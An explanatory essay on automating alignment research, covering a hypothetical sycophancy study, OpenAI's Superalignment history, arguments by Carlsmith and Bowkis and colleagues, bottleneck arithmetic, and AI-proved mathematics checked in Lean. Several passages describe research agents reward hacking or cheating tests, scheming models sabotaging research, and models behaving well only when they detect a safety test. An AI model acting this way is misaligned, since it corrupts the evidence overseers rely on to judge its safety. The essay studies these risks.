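# What AI in science so far shows about automating alignment research

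## What it means to automate alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what people intend, and on testing whether they do. A chatbot that tells users whatever they want to hear has an alignment problem, and so does a coding assistant that rewrites the tests so that its broken program passes. Automating alignment research means giving AI systems a growing share of this work. The system is usually a research agent, which is a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude) with tools to carry out several research steps by itself, such as writing code, running an experiment and reading the results.

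Automation comes in degrees. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists more than sixty things that researchers at leading AI companies do and rates how far current AI automates each, from 0 to 5. At 2, the AI speeds up parts of a task while a person mostly directs the work and reviews all of it. At 4, the AI completes most of the task from a general request, and the person corrects its course and approves the result. People are mostly uninvolved only at 5. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective, but the scale is useful because "AI does alignment research" could describe almost any level on it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds that AI could match the top human experts at this research without "hand-off", the point at which people stop playing a meaningful part in keeping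 the research safe and sound.

### What alignment researchers do

Much of alignment research is empirical work in which people train models and test them. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gives the example of deliberately training a model to misbehave and then checking whether the available detection methods catch it.

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. A language model computes with long lists of numbers, and a researcher can train a small classifier, called a probe, to classify them. The probe might detect whether the model is stating something true or something it has the information to recognize as false.

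Formal work produces proofs. A theorist might try to show that when two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, the honest one has a winning strategy, given certain assumptions about the judge. A correct proof would establish the theorem, but not whether real judges meet those assumptions.

That leaves conceptual work, which is deciding what to measure and why. For example, if a model behaves well whenever it can tell that it is being tested, researchers have to decide what would count as evidence about its behavior the rest of the time. Neither an experiment nor a proof answers that directly, so they have to rely on what Carlsmith calls "just thinking about it". Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, also counts designing benchmarks and metrics as conceptual work, although researchers do it alongside their experiments and often find it the hardest part.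 Cotton-Barratt treats direct alignment work as a separate category, meaning the engineering work of making a particular system better aligned, for instance by auditing its training data.

### One small study from start to finish

Epoch AI divides AI research into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. For alignment, a finer division is useful, especially near the end of a project, where much of the judgment is needed. That gives nine steps: choosing the question, surveying the literature, proposing a method, designing the experiment, writing code, running it, interpreting the results, checking them, and judging what they add up to.

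Take a study that aims to make a chatbot flatter its users less. Researchers call the fault sycophancy, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describe as caving to a user's stated belief instead of holding the truth. (The study and its numbers are made up, but the procedure resembles the one that Chen and colleagues gave to their research agents.)

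*Choosing the question* involves deciding what counts as flattery. A chatbot can praise a bad poem, or it can drop a correct answer because the user objects. The team chooses to study dropped answers, partly because there is a right answer to score against. *Surveying the literature* turns up the training methods others have tried and the tests they used. The team then *proposes a method*, which is to train the chatbot on conversations in which a user insists on something false and the assistant politely sticks to the truth.

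In *designing the experiment*, the team decides what to compare. It will score the chatbot on 100 scripted conversations before and after training, and check that training does not damage the chatbot's general abilities. The scripted conversations are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the property the team cares about. The team can't measure how often the chatbot will flatter future users, so it counts how often the chatbot gives way in the script.

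*Writing code* and *running it* come next, usually more than once. Before training, the chatbot gives way in 60 of the 100 conversations. After the first attempt, it gives way in 45. The team then tries many variations, rewording the training conversations, adding more of them, and adjusting the training settings, and keeps the changes that improve the score. This is called hill-climbing. After fifty more variations, the chatbot gives way in only 10 conversations.

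*Interpreting the results* means asking what explains the 10. The chatbot may have learned to hold to the truth, or it may have learned to contradict everybody, which would score just as well here because the user is wrong in every scripted conversation. The second possibility would be reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way its designers did not intend. A model can do this when its training rewards it, and a research agent can do it too, for example by slipping the test questions into the training data.

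The team *checks* the results with a held-out test, one kept from the researchers (or the agent) until the method was final. In these new conversations the user is sometimes right. The chatbot now gives way to wrong users in 30 cases out of 100, and as a side effect it rejects a quarter of the corrections it should have accepted. The improvement is real but much smaller than it looked, partly because the best of fifty variations probably owes some of its score to chance. Other checks include repeating the training with different random starting points, reading the code for mistakes, and trying the method on a larger model.

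The last part is *judging what the results add up to*. For the flattery study, this means asking whether the chatbot is more honest in general and whether the same training would work on its successor. A company that wants to release the successor needs an overall safety assessment, which uses all the evidence to estimate how likely the system is to be misaligned. The flattery study is a small part of that evidence, and combining it with the rest is hard. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model is safe. The risk looks low if the papers are independent, but if all ten rest on the same assumption about how models work, they can all be wrong together, and the true risk is much higher.

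### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

It is easy to tell whether the team's script runs, but much harder to tell whether the study shows anything about honesty. This difference strongly affects which tasks AI systems can take over. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute call a task crisp if people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer. Proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp tasks. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it.

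Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. People recognize pictures of buses without trouble, though hardly anyone could write down exactly what makes something a picture of a bus. A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgment is systematically wrong. A lab can correct for random mistakes by asking more reviewers, but if the reviewers share a blind spot, ten approvals are little more informative than one, and approval is no longer a sign that the work is correct.

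In the flattery study, the coding and running are mostly crisp, while the choice of question and the interpretation are fuzzy. Bowkis and colleagues give adding up the results at the end as one of their main examples of a hard-to-supervise task. The labels fit whole steps only loosely, though. Even in an automated search for bad behavior, which looks crisp, the agent has to decide which behaviors to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret what happened.

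AI capabilities research, which aims to make systems more able, has fewer of these problems. Researchers train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know whether a deployed model will take harmful actions, but nobody can safely find out by letting a dangerous model try. They depend on proxies such as honesty tests and probes, and have to judge how much the results show about what the model will do once deployed.

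The division of labor between people and agents shifts in the same way. In the early stage described by Bowkis and colleagues, agents work to improve scores on metrics, build test environments and monitor other models, while people set the targets and put together the safety assessment. In the later stage, agents invent the metrics and research directions, and increasingly write the assessments too. People then mainly review the results, much as a funding body reviews the results of its grants.

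### Where the plan came from

Jan Leike, then on the alignment team at OpenAI, set out the plan in March 2022. Leike proposed that researchers first build an AI system aligned well enough, and good enough at research, to help align more capable later systems, rather than aim for a complete solution by human effort. Borrowing a start-up term, Leike called this a minimal viable product for alignment. The plan rested largely on the belief that judging a research idea is often easier than having one. Leike conceded that such a system might speed up AI progress in general even more than it helped alignment.

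OpenAI adopted the plan on July 5, 2023, when it announced a new team, Superalignment, to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, would lead it. The company gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI far smarter than people, and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Three weeks later, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Leike split the work into two parts. The first was designing and running experiments, which he expected machine learning in general to become very good at automating. The second was working out which directions and ideas to pursue, and he saw automating that as the alignment team's own job.

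The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power...*, that OpenAI never gave the team anything close to the promised share and routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One said that nobody had ever settled how to count the 20%, which might have meant a fifth every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the last year. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply with its other research teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

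The plan continued after the team disbanded. Leike went to Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and is a co-author of its 2026 experiment with what it calls automated alignment researchers. OpenAI kept the goal in a broader form. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), in September 2026 the company reached its target of an automated "research intern", a system that can do clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says it could also serve as an alignment researcher. For now, people still do most of the work in Leike's second bucket. At OpenAI, they set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and when the company sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's six phases, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction.

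### Three things that studies measure

Some studies of AI in research measure how well an agent does alone, others how much faster people work with AI, and others whether a field's output improves. It is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

The most common tests have an agent work alone. Researchers give it a task and score the result. Scoring requires tasks whose success is easy to verify, so these tests cover a narrow part of research, as AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out. Epoch AI contrasts a typical test task, training one small model, with coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code and with no clear criterion of success.

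Uplift is how much more people achieve with a tool than without it, or than with an older one. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, distinguishes uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in the value of the work. These differ because people change what they do when they get a new tool. If an agent lets a researcher draw charts ten times faster, the researcher will draw many more, including some that weren't worth the time before. The charts the researcher would have drawn anyway take a tenth of the time, but the week's work does not become ten times as valuable.

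A high score does not guarantee uplift. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) links to a note on code changes that pass the automatic tests of SWE-bench, a standard programming benchmark. According to the note's title, many of these changes would not be accepted into the actual project. Someone has to spend time identifying them. A score can also understate uplift. At OpenAI, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An agent that needs help partway through may fail a test it must complete alone and still save its user most of a day.

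Turning faster work by individuals into progress for the whole field is harder still. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But the company's computing power had also grown a lot in that period, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from the agents. OpenAI also expects overall progress to lag behind these figures, because the steps that AI cannot do take up more and more of people's time.

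Simple arithmetic shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that coding and running experiments take a share *p* of a project's time, and that AI makes them *s* times faster while everything else stays as it was. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If coding and running experiments take half of a project's time, making them ten times faster makes the whole project about 1.8 times faster. Even if they took no time, the project would be only twice as fast, because the other half goes to work such as choosing the question and interpreting the results.

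The output of alignment research is also hard to measure. A lab could produce ten times as many methods for reducing flattery, all tuned to the same scripted conversations, and learn very little more about whether its chatbot is honest. Speeding up alignment research is also not enough if capabilities research speeds up more. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that existing data, which come mainly from capability benchmarks, may not show which of the two is speeding up more.

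## Arguments about which research can be handed over

If machines do capabilities research while people do alignment research, alignment will probably fall behind. Carlsmith gives this as a main reason to automate alignment research as well, and thinks people have a real chance of doing so safely if they do the work in the right order. Bowkis and colleagues think such a plan could lead a company to release a dangerous model, fully confident that it was safe, even if none of the company's AI agents had hidden aims. Both arguments depend on whether people can tell good research from bad, and the disagreement is mostly about how far that ability will extend.

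### Start with what people can check

Developers can train an AI system on any work they can grade. Even without training on the grades, they can use them to keep adjusting the system until its work is good. What they can automate therefore depends largely on what they can grade, and Carlsmith sorts research on that basis.

Some research has a single number to improve, such as how accurately a model predicts internet text. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, researchers can disagree about more, such as whether a hypothesis fits the rest of the data, but further experiments or proofs usually settle the disagreement. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy, futurism and some alignment work, experiments and proofs can't settle disagreements in time. These categories depend on how people check the work, not on the kind of thinking that went into it. Relativity was a huge conceptual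 advance, but it counts as normal science because physicists could test its predictions.

Most alignment experiments look like normal science, which people have a good record of judging. The experiments also run at computer speed and often need much less computing power than capabilities experiments. Carlsmith therefore expects developers can automate this experimental work up to the level of the best human researchers. They could then use the resulting AI agents to run a huge number of experiments on methods for judging AI work, and use the improved methods to automate conceptual research.

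One such experiment would keep recent string theory results out of an AI system's training data, then ask physicists from other fields to reproduce them with the system's help. The physicists couldn't judge the work unaided, but the experimenters could check it against the known results. Another would plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether people who missed them can find them with AI assistance.

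These experiments test ways of judging an output, but people can also judge the process that produced it. Carlsmith calls these output-focused and process-focused evaluation. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can check its claims or, if they can't follow the mathematics, ask who wrote and reviewed it. Most real judgments use both kinds of evaluation. For example, a detective who believes a detailed alibi is relying on the story, but also on the suspect not being clever enough to invent so many consistent details.

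People usually have good reason to think that their human colleagues are trying to do good work, but with AI systems, developers have to collect this evidence about process. They can judge some outputs with AI help, for example by splitting a paper into pieces that a person can check or by having two systems debate its merits. (Methods like these are called scalable oversight.) But Carlsmith doubts that a crowd of untrained people could judge a new string theory paper this way. When even this help isn't enough, developers need to know how a system's behavior carries over from work they can grade to work they can't. They might train it on easy physics problems, check it on medium ones, and use the result to predict how it will do on problems too hard to grade. They can also look inside the system for signs of deception.

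Carlsmith sees many ways that automating alignment research could fail. Graders may reward work that flatters their own views, overlook cheating, or not know how to judge a result. A system might also be scheming, which means secretly working toward its own aims. It could then sabotage the research or withhold good ideas, and its performance on easy problems would be weak evidence about hard ones, because it could be pretending to cooperate. The company may also lack enough training data, since alignment is a young field with few good examples, or the agents might arrive too late to do enough work.

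The step from experimental to conceptual research looks like the weakest part of the argument. People can check a gap that an agent points out in a safety argument, but they have nothing comparable to check when it reports no gaps. Carlsmith responds to the worry about circularity that developers may not need much new conceptual work to build a good conceptual researcher, much as they don't need to advance physics to build an AI physicist. But he grants that deciding whether such a system is safe is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence.

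If Carlsmith is right, AI should succeed earliest, and its results should hold up best, where a proof checker or an experiment can show whether a result is correct. The second half of the argument is harder to test. It requires that agents' experiments help people judge work they could not judge before.

### A wrong safety assessment without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues focus on how the pieces of research fit together. In their version of the plan, each generation of agents helps produce the overall safety assessment of the next. If the estimated risk is low enough, the company deploys the new generation, which then helps assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues worry that an assessment could be convincing but wrong. They set aside sabotage and cases where the research fails and everyone knows it.

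Science usually recovers from its mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through a medium called the ether, and physicists abandoned the idea only after experiments and then relativity undermined it. That error delayed progress, but an overoptimistic safety assessment may go uncorrected until a company has deployed a misaligned model, when it could be too late to correct anything.

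Human researchers can make this kind of mistake as well, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why the errors of AI researchers would be harder to spot:

- Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve of. This removes the mistakes that judges notice and leaves the ones they miss, so the remaining errors collect in the reviewers' blind spots.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model taking the test can see the name.
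- Copies of one model share their training and their weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior), so they tend to be wrong about the same things. A second agent's agreement may add little.
- Agents can produce far more research than people can review. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates that 10,000 agents would write about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, some ten thousand times what 1,000 people could read if it were their full-time job.
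- The case for the safety of a system much smarter than people may rest on concepts that no person can follow.

Some of these reasons are weaker than others. Reviewers can learn an agent's odd habits, and arguments beyond human understanding are mainly a problem for later systems. Lermen's figure includes everything the agents write, but reviewers could skip most of it, just as they don't read all of a colleague's notes. Shared blind spots and training for approval are harder to dismiss because both follow from how companies already build these systems.

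### Ten studies with one assumption

Blind spots shared across studies can badly mislead someone who adds up the evidence. In a hypothetical example, a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its new model is misaligned. It runs ten studies, and the model passes them all. An aligned model always passes, while a misaligned one passes any given study 55% of the time. If the studies are independent, a misaligned model passes all ten with probability 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25%. After ten passes, the chance that this model is misaligned is also about 0.25%, or 1 in 400.

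Now suppose that all ten studies assume the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, and that there is a 10% chance this assumption is false. A misaligned model passes all ten studies if the assumption is false, and has a 50% chance of passing each one if it is true. Each study alone is as good as before, because a misaligned model passes it with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. But a misaligned model now passes all ten with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 10%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model that passes all ten is misaligned is 0.101/(1 + 0.101), which is about 9%, or 1 in 11.

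| Studies passed | Chance of misalignment if the studies are independent | Chance of misalignment if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 9.2% |
| 100 | practically zero | 9.1% |

Ninety more studies of the same kind barely change the answer, but a single study that doesn't rely on the assumption and catches half of all misaligned models would lower the 9.2% to 4.8%. An agent workforce that can run many studies with little effort is therefore much more useful if somebody has it work on the assumption.

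That is probably the best practical reply to Bowkis and colleagues, but it works only for assumptions that somebody has noticed. They warn that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two look related. The dependence can also appear suddenly. For example, if a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every study that ruled this out fails at once. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from safety engineering, drawing networks that show which pieces of evidence depend on which. Another option is to base the assessment on a few key papers. This makes the evidence easier to combine, but everyone then has to trust whoever chose the papers, which may also be an agent.

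Carlsmith's essay replies more broadly that drug companies and business planners also lose out when an AI system tells them what they want to hear, so there will be a lot of money for solving the grading problem. It adds that the agents only need to match the best human researchers, so their work should be easier to judge than a superintelligence's. But Carlsmith also cautions that the solutions could come too late and that a mistake about safety could do far more harm than a failed product. Agents should also be compared with human researchers working in a hurry, who share assumptions with one another too, and Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how much worse agents would be.

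Later studies can help test the argument made by Bowkis and colleagues. If it is right, reviewers should catch faulty code more often than faulty interpretations, and different agents should make the same mistakes more often than different people do.

### Whether capabilities research is easier to automate

Lermen argues that automation favors capabilities research because agents there have benchmarks to aim at. On SWE-bench Verified, the best public models went from about 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. Alignment researchers mostly have to use proxies. Lermen reasons that a model can make these unreliable by recognizing a safety test and behaving well until it is over, whereas it can't pass a hard programming test without knowing how to program. In Anthropic's tests of its Mythos Preview model, the model mentioned being tested in about 1% of transcripts, while probes of its internal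 workings found signs of this awareness in 29%. Lermen adds that alignment researchers face questions that don't come up in capabilities research, such as what it means for a system to be aligned.

The argument is strong for alignment as a whole but weaker for individual tasks. Plenty of alignment work can be scored, including attempts to make models flatter their users less. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect companies to automate AI research early, partly because it has many clear measures of success. But one of their examples of AI systems beating human experts is a safety research problem. Capabilities research also involves many judgments that nobody can score in advance, such as which ideas deserve an expensive training run. Its scores can mislead too, because agents also cheat on programming tests.

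The clearer difference is that a company that misjudges a model's honesty may not find out until the model does harm. If it misjudges a training method, it finds out when the new model performs worse than expected, and it can try again.

A fair test would therefore compare similar tasks in the two fields. Agents should raise scores about as easily in alignment as in capabilities research, and struggle in both with choosing questions and interpreting results. If they do much worse in alignment even on tasks that have a good scoring method, Lermen's argument is stronger than it looks here.

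### How much the remaining work holds things back

Even if agents are equally good at scored tasks in both fields, capabilities research could still speed up more than alignment research because more of its work consists of such tasks. The size of the difference follows from the bottleneck formula (Amdahl's law), which gives a project's speed-up as 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*), where *p* is the share of the work that AI speeds up and *s* is how many times faster that share goes.

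Suppose agents can take over tasks that fill 70% of the time in an alignment project, and do them ten times faster. Those tasks now take 7% of the original time and the rest still takes 30%, so the whole project goes 2.7 times faster. Infinitely fast agents would raise this only to 3.3. If agents could take over 90% of a capabilities project, the same tenfold speed would make it go 5.3 times faster, and infinitely fast agents would raise this to 10. These shares are invented, but as long as capabilities research has the larger one, the gap between the two speedups grows as agents get faster. For alignment research, handing over new kinds of task would help more than speeding up the tasks that agents already do.

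The real gain could be smaller than the formula gives, because the remaining work may grow. If checking the agents' output takes extra time equal to 20% of the original project, the gain drops from 2.7 to about 1.8.

It could also be larger. Estimates of *p* usually come from how people spend their time now, which, as *AI's most important number has never been measured* points out, differs from the minimum the work requires of them. People also change what they do when part of their work gets faster. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends half the day on documents and half on code, and whose coding becomes five times faster. For the old mix of work, the formula gives a gain of 67%. If the engineer produces more code for each document, and the value of the work depends on both in a simple way, the gain in value is 124%. Measuring the time saved on the new mix would give 200%,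 which is too high.

The formula also assumes that nothing can stand in for the slow part. Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without the other. As σ rises, they become more like butter and margarine. Kwa (2026) uses a general version of the formula, in which people divide their time as well as they can:

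speed-up = [*p* · *s*^(σ − 1) + (1 − *p*)]^(1/(σ − 1)).

At σ = 0, this is the bottleneck formula. At σ = 1 it is undefined, but its limit is *s*^*p*. For *p* = 0.7, the results vary a lot.

| σ | Speed-up when *s* = 10 | Speed-up when *s* is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 11 |
| 1 | 5.0 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 7.3 | no ceiling |

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, builds an economic model from the same ingredients and assumes that σ is below 1, so the slow tasks always set a ceiling eventually. In practice σ probably depends on the kind of research. If agents can run a thousand versions of an experiment for the old price of one, a team may not need anyone with the judgment to pick the right version in advance. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI models choose experiments, builds this trade-off between judgment and experiments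 into its definition of research judgment, so that a researcher with twice the baseline's judgment reaches the same score in half the time on the same hardware.

More computing power doesn't always make up for poor choices, though. When *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reran OpenAI's Codex agent on more powerful chips, the average score AI reviewers gave its papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The study concludes that the agent's weakness was in designing experiments. Running many trials also helps only if the score used to pick the winner is reliable. If an agent tries a thousand variations against a flawed honesty test, at least one will probably exploit the flaw.

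Some evidence suggests that the strict formula is too pessimistic for AI companies. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, as Kwa assumes, and extra code were useless without more of everything else, code output could at most have doubled. Kwa estimates that coding agents let Anthropic's researchers get about 2.5 times as much done, although others at METR, where Kwa works, disagree. That estimate could be too high if AI writes longer code for the same job, or if much of the new code is barely useful. Overall progress would rise by less than that, because experiments also need computing power.

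None of this measures alignment research directly. But if judgment is the slow part of alignment work, and inexpensive experiments can't replace it, we would expect trials and surveys of AI use to show large time savings on coding and much smaller ones on whole projects. We would also expect researchers to be spending more of their day choosing questions and checking results.

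## Mathematics, where proofs can be checked by machine

In 2026, AI got furthest in mathematics, as we would expect if it does best where a computer can grade the work. On a single day in October, OpenAI published hundreds of results on open problems. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Both projects could use a far better grader than alignment researchers have. How relevant these results are to alignment depends on what that grader checks and what people still had to do.

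### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians usually write proofs in a mixture of prose and formulas, and skip steps that a trained reader can fill in. A formal proof includes every step. Lean is a programming language for writing formal proofs. Its core, a fairly small program called the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier theorems.

A number is even if it is twice some whole number. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers, 2*k* and 2*m*, is even, a mathematician has to supply a whole number whose double is that sum. The mathematician supplies *k* + *m*, and Lean confirms that 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*), using a rule of arithmetic that somebody has already proved. Lean would have rejected a proof that supplied *k* × *m*, however convincing the explanation around it.

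Most people who write proofs in Lean build on Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that human experts have checked, rather than starting from the axioms. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and fill it in later, so anyone who receives a finished proof needs to check that no "sorry" remains.

Formalizing an ordinary proof, which here means rewriting it in Lean, used to be slow work for specialists. AI systems can now do much of it, and they can use Lean to check their own attempts. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) foresee AI systems that write formal proofs as they reason, check them in Lean and drop any reasoning that fails. That would remove a serious weakness of earlier models, which often wrote informal proofs that were plausible but false.

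### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on about 370 problems. People did very little work on each one. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

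The company didn't explain in its announcement how it picked the problems. But they were open problems, so mathematicians had already stated them precisely and in many cases spent decades deciding that they mattered. Mathematicians had therefore done much of the first step of research, choosing the question, before the model started.

The model made progress on about 9% of the problems. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, caution that successes don't mean much unless we know how many attempts failed and how much human guidance the successful ones needed. That warning is fair when comparing the model with a mathematician, but a high failure rate does less harm in mathematics than in other fields because proofs can be checked by machine.

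Suppose an agent answers 4,000 questions, gets 370 right, and presents every answer with the same confidence. A checker that never passes a wrong answer leaves 370 good results. A reviewer who catches 95% of the wrong answers still lets about 180 through, so a third of the accepted results are false. (These numbers are only an illustration. OpenAI's model may well have given up on many problems instead of offering a false proof.)

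Fewer than half of OpenAI's papers came with Lean code that a machine can check. Kevin Buzzard, a formalization expert at Imperial College London, notes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day over a sign error, and that none of the three had come with Lean code.

### Matching the code to the theorem

A Lean check shows that the code proves the statement in the file, but someone still has to confirm that the statement is the one people intended.

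Buzzard uses Fermat's Last Theorem to illustrate the problem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. His two lines of code look like this theorem, but they cover all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. The statement is therefore false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean compiles it anyway, because a false statement can be well formed.

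Nobody could prove that version. A more dangerous mistake is to write a statement so weak that it is trivial to prove. If the author had accidentally required *n* to be both above 3 and below 3, no numbers would qualify, and Lean would accept a proof of a line or two.

Any mathematician who knows Lean would spot the stray zero. Other statements take far longer to read, usually because Mathlib doesn't yet have the concepts they need. Buzzard describes a case where it took more than 10,000 lines of new code just to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, without proving it.

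Of 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, Buzzard found around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem. It published whatever code it had, and Buzzard's impression is that some of the formalizations were unfinished.

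This also makes it hard to say how much of the release Lean has checked. Besides the 290 theorems, Buzzard's post puts the share at around 45% of the papers, or about 325. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on AI and mathematics, puts it at about a third of the results. OpenAI said it would keep adding formalizations, so some of the difference may come from when each count was made, and more may come from what was counted. Excluding the 38 that leave out the main theorem reduces the 290 to 252, or 35% of the papers.

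Even when the statements match, Lean may have checked a different argument from the one in the paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a short, wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative for *x* ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the correct factorization is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to put this argument into Lean, the chatbot found the right factors and returned a valid proof. Anyone told only that "the proof compiles in Lean" would have thought the original was correct.

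The same thing happened on a larger scale with the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of these equations can blow up in finite time, with a paper and Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that one estimate requires four extra derivatives of a function in the paper but five in the code, so the code proves a weaker estimate. They do not say that the paper is wrong, and the Lean check still establishes the theorem. But a mathematician who uses the paper's stronger estimate is relying on a step that was not checked in Lean.

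They also prove that faithfully translating mathematical prose into Lean is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. This is a worst-case result about ambiguous language, so it doesn't prevent anyone from comparing a particular paper with its code, as they did.

### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 25 primes up to 100. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and a fairly simple formula approximates how many there are up to a given number *x*. The Riemann hypothesis, if true, means that the formula's error grows no faster than about √*x* times the logarithm of *x*. Riemann worked with the zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to complex numbers *s*. He conjectured that every zero of this function has real part 1/2, apart from some well-understood zeros at the negative even numbers.

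An earlier attempt with Claude had failed. Anthropic then asked an unreleased version of the model to "take a real stab" at the problem. The model didn't find a proof, but it raised the known lower bound on the share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

The successful attempt depended much more on a person. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been interested in the problem since he was a student. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a digest of news about AI in science, cites Quanta's contrast between his months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude and the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's results. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge said he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together,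 and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Nobody has rerun the project without him, so it is hard to say how much his guidance contributed.

On November 20, he released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib certified it the next day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes what they checked:

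1. The statement was right. Mathlib already contained the Riemann hypothesis as a formal statement, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiled. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
3. The code proved that statement. Someone wrote a separate file containing only the statement from Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it was exactly what Alpöge's library proved.
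4. The proof was valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several other checkers written in different programming languages.

The fourth check matters because Lean's kernel has had a bug that could have made it accept a false proof, and an AI trying hard to get a proof accepted might find another. Two of the additional checkers come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. All the additional checkers ran on an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code hidden in the library could not interfere.

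Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports another full check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors. Rubinstein ran it using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The check didn't rely on Claude's opinion of Claude's proof, because the agent only ran programs whose results don't depend on who starts them. Rubinstein also published the scripts so that others can repeat the check.

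People had more to read for the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the conjecture to a family of similar functions, because Alpöge's release covers it with its own statements instead of ones from Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through those statements clause by clause. In two places, changing "greater than 0" to "at least 0" would include zeros with the wrong real part and make the statement false. People have to check this wording because a proof checker can't determine which version mathematicians meant.

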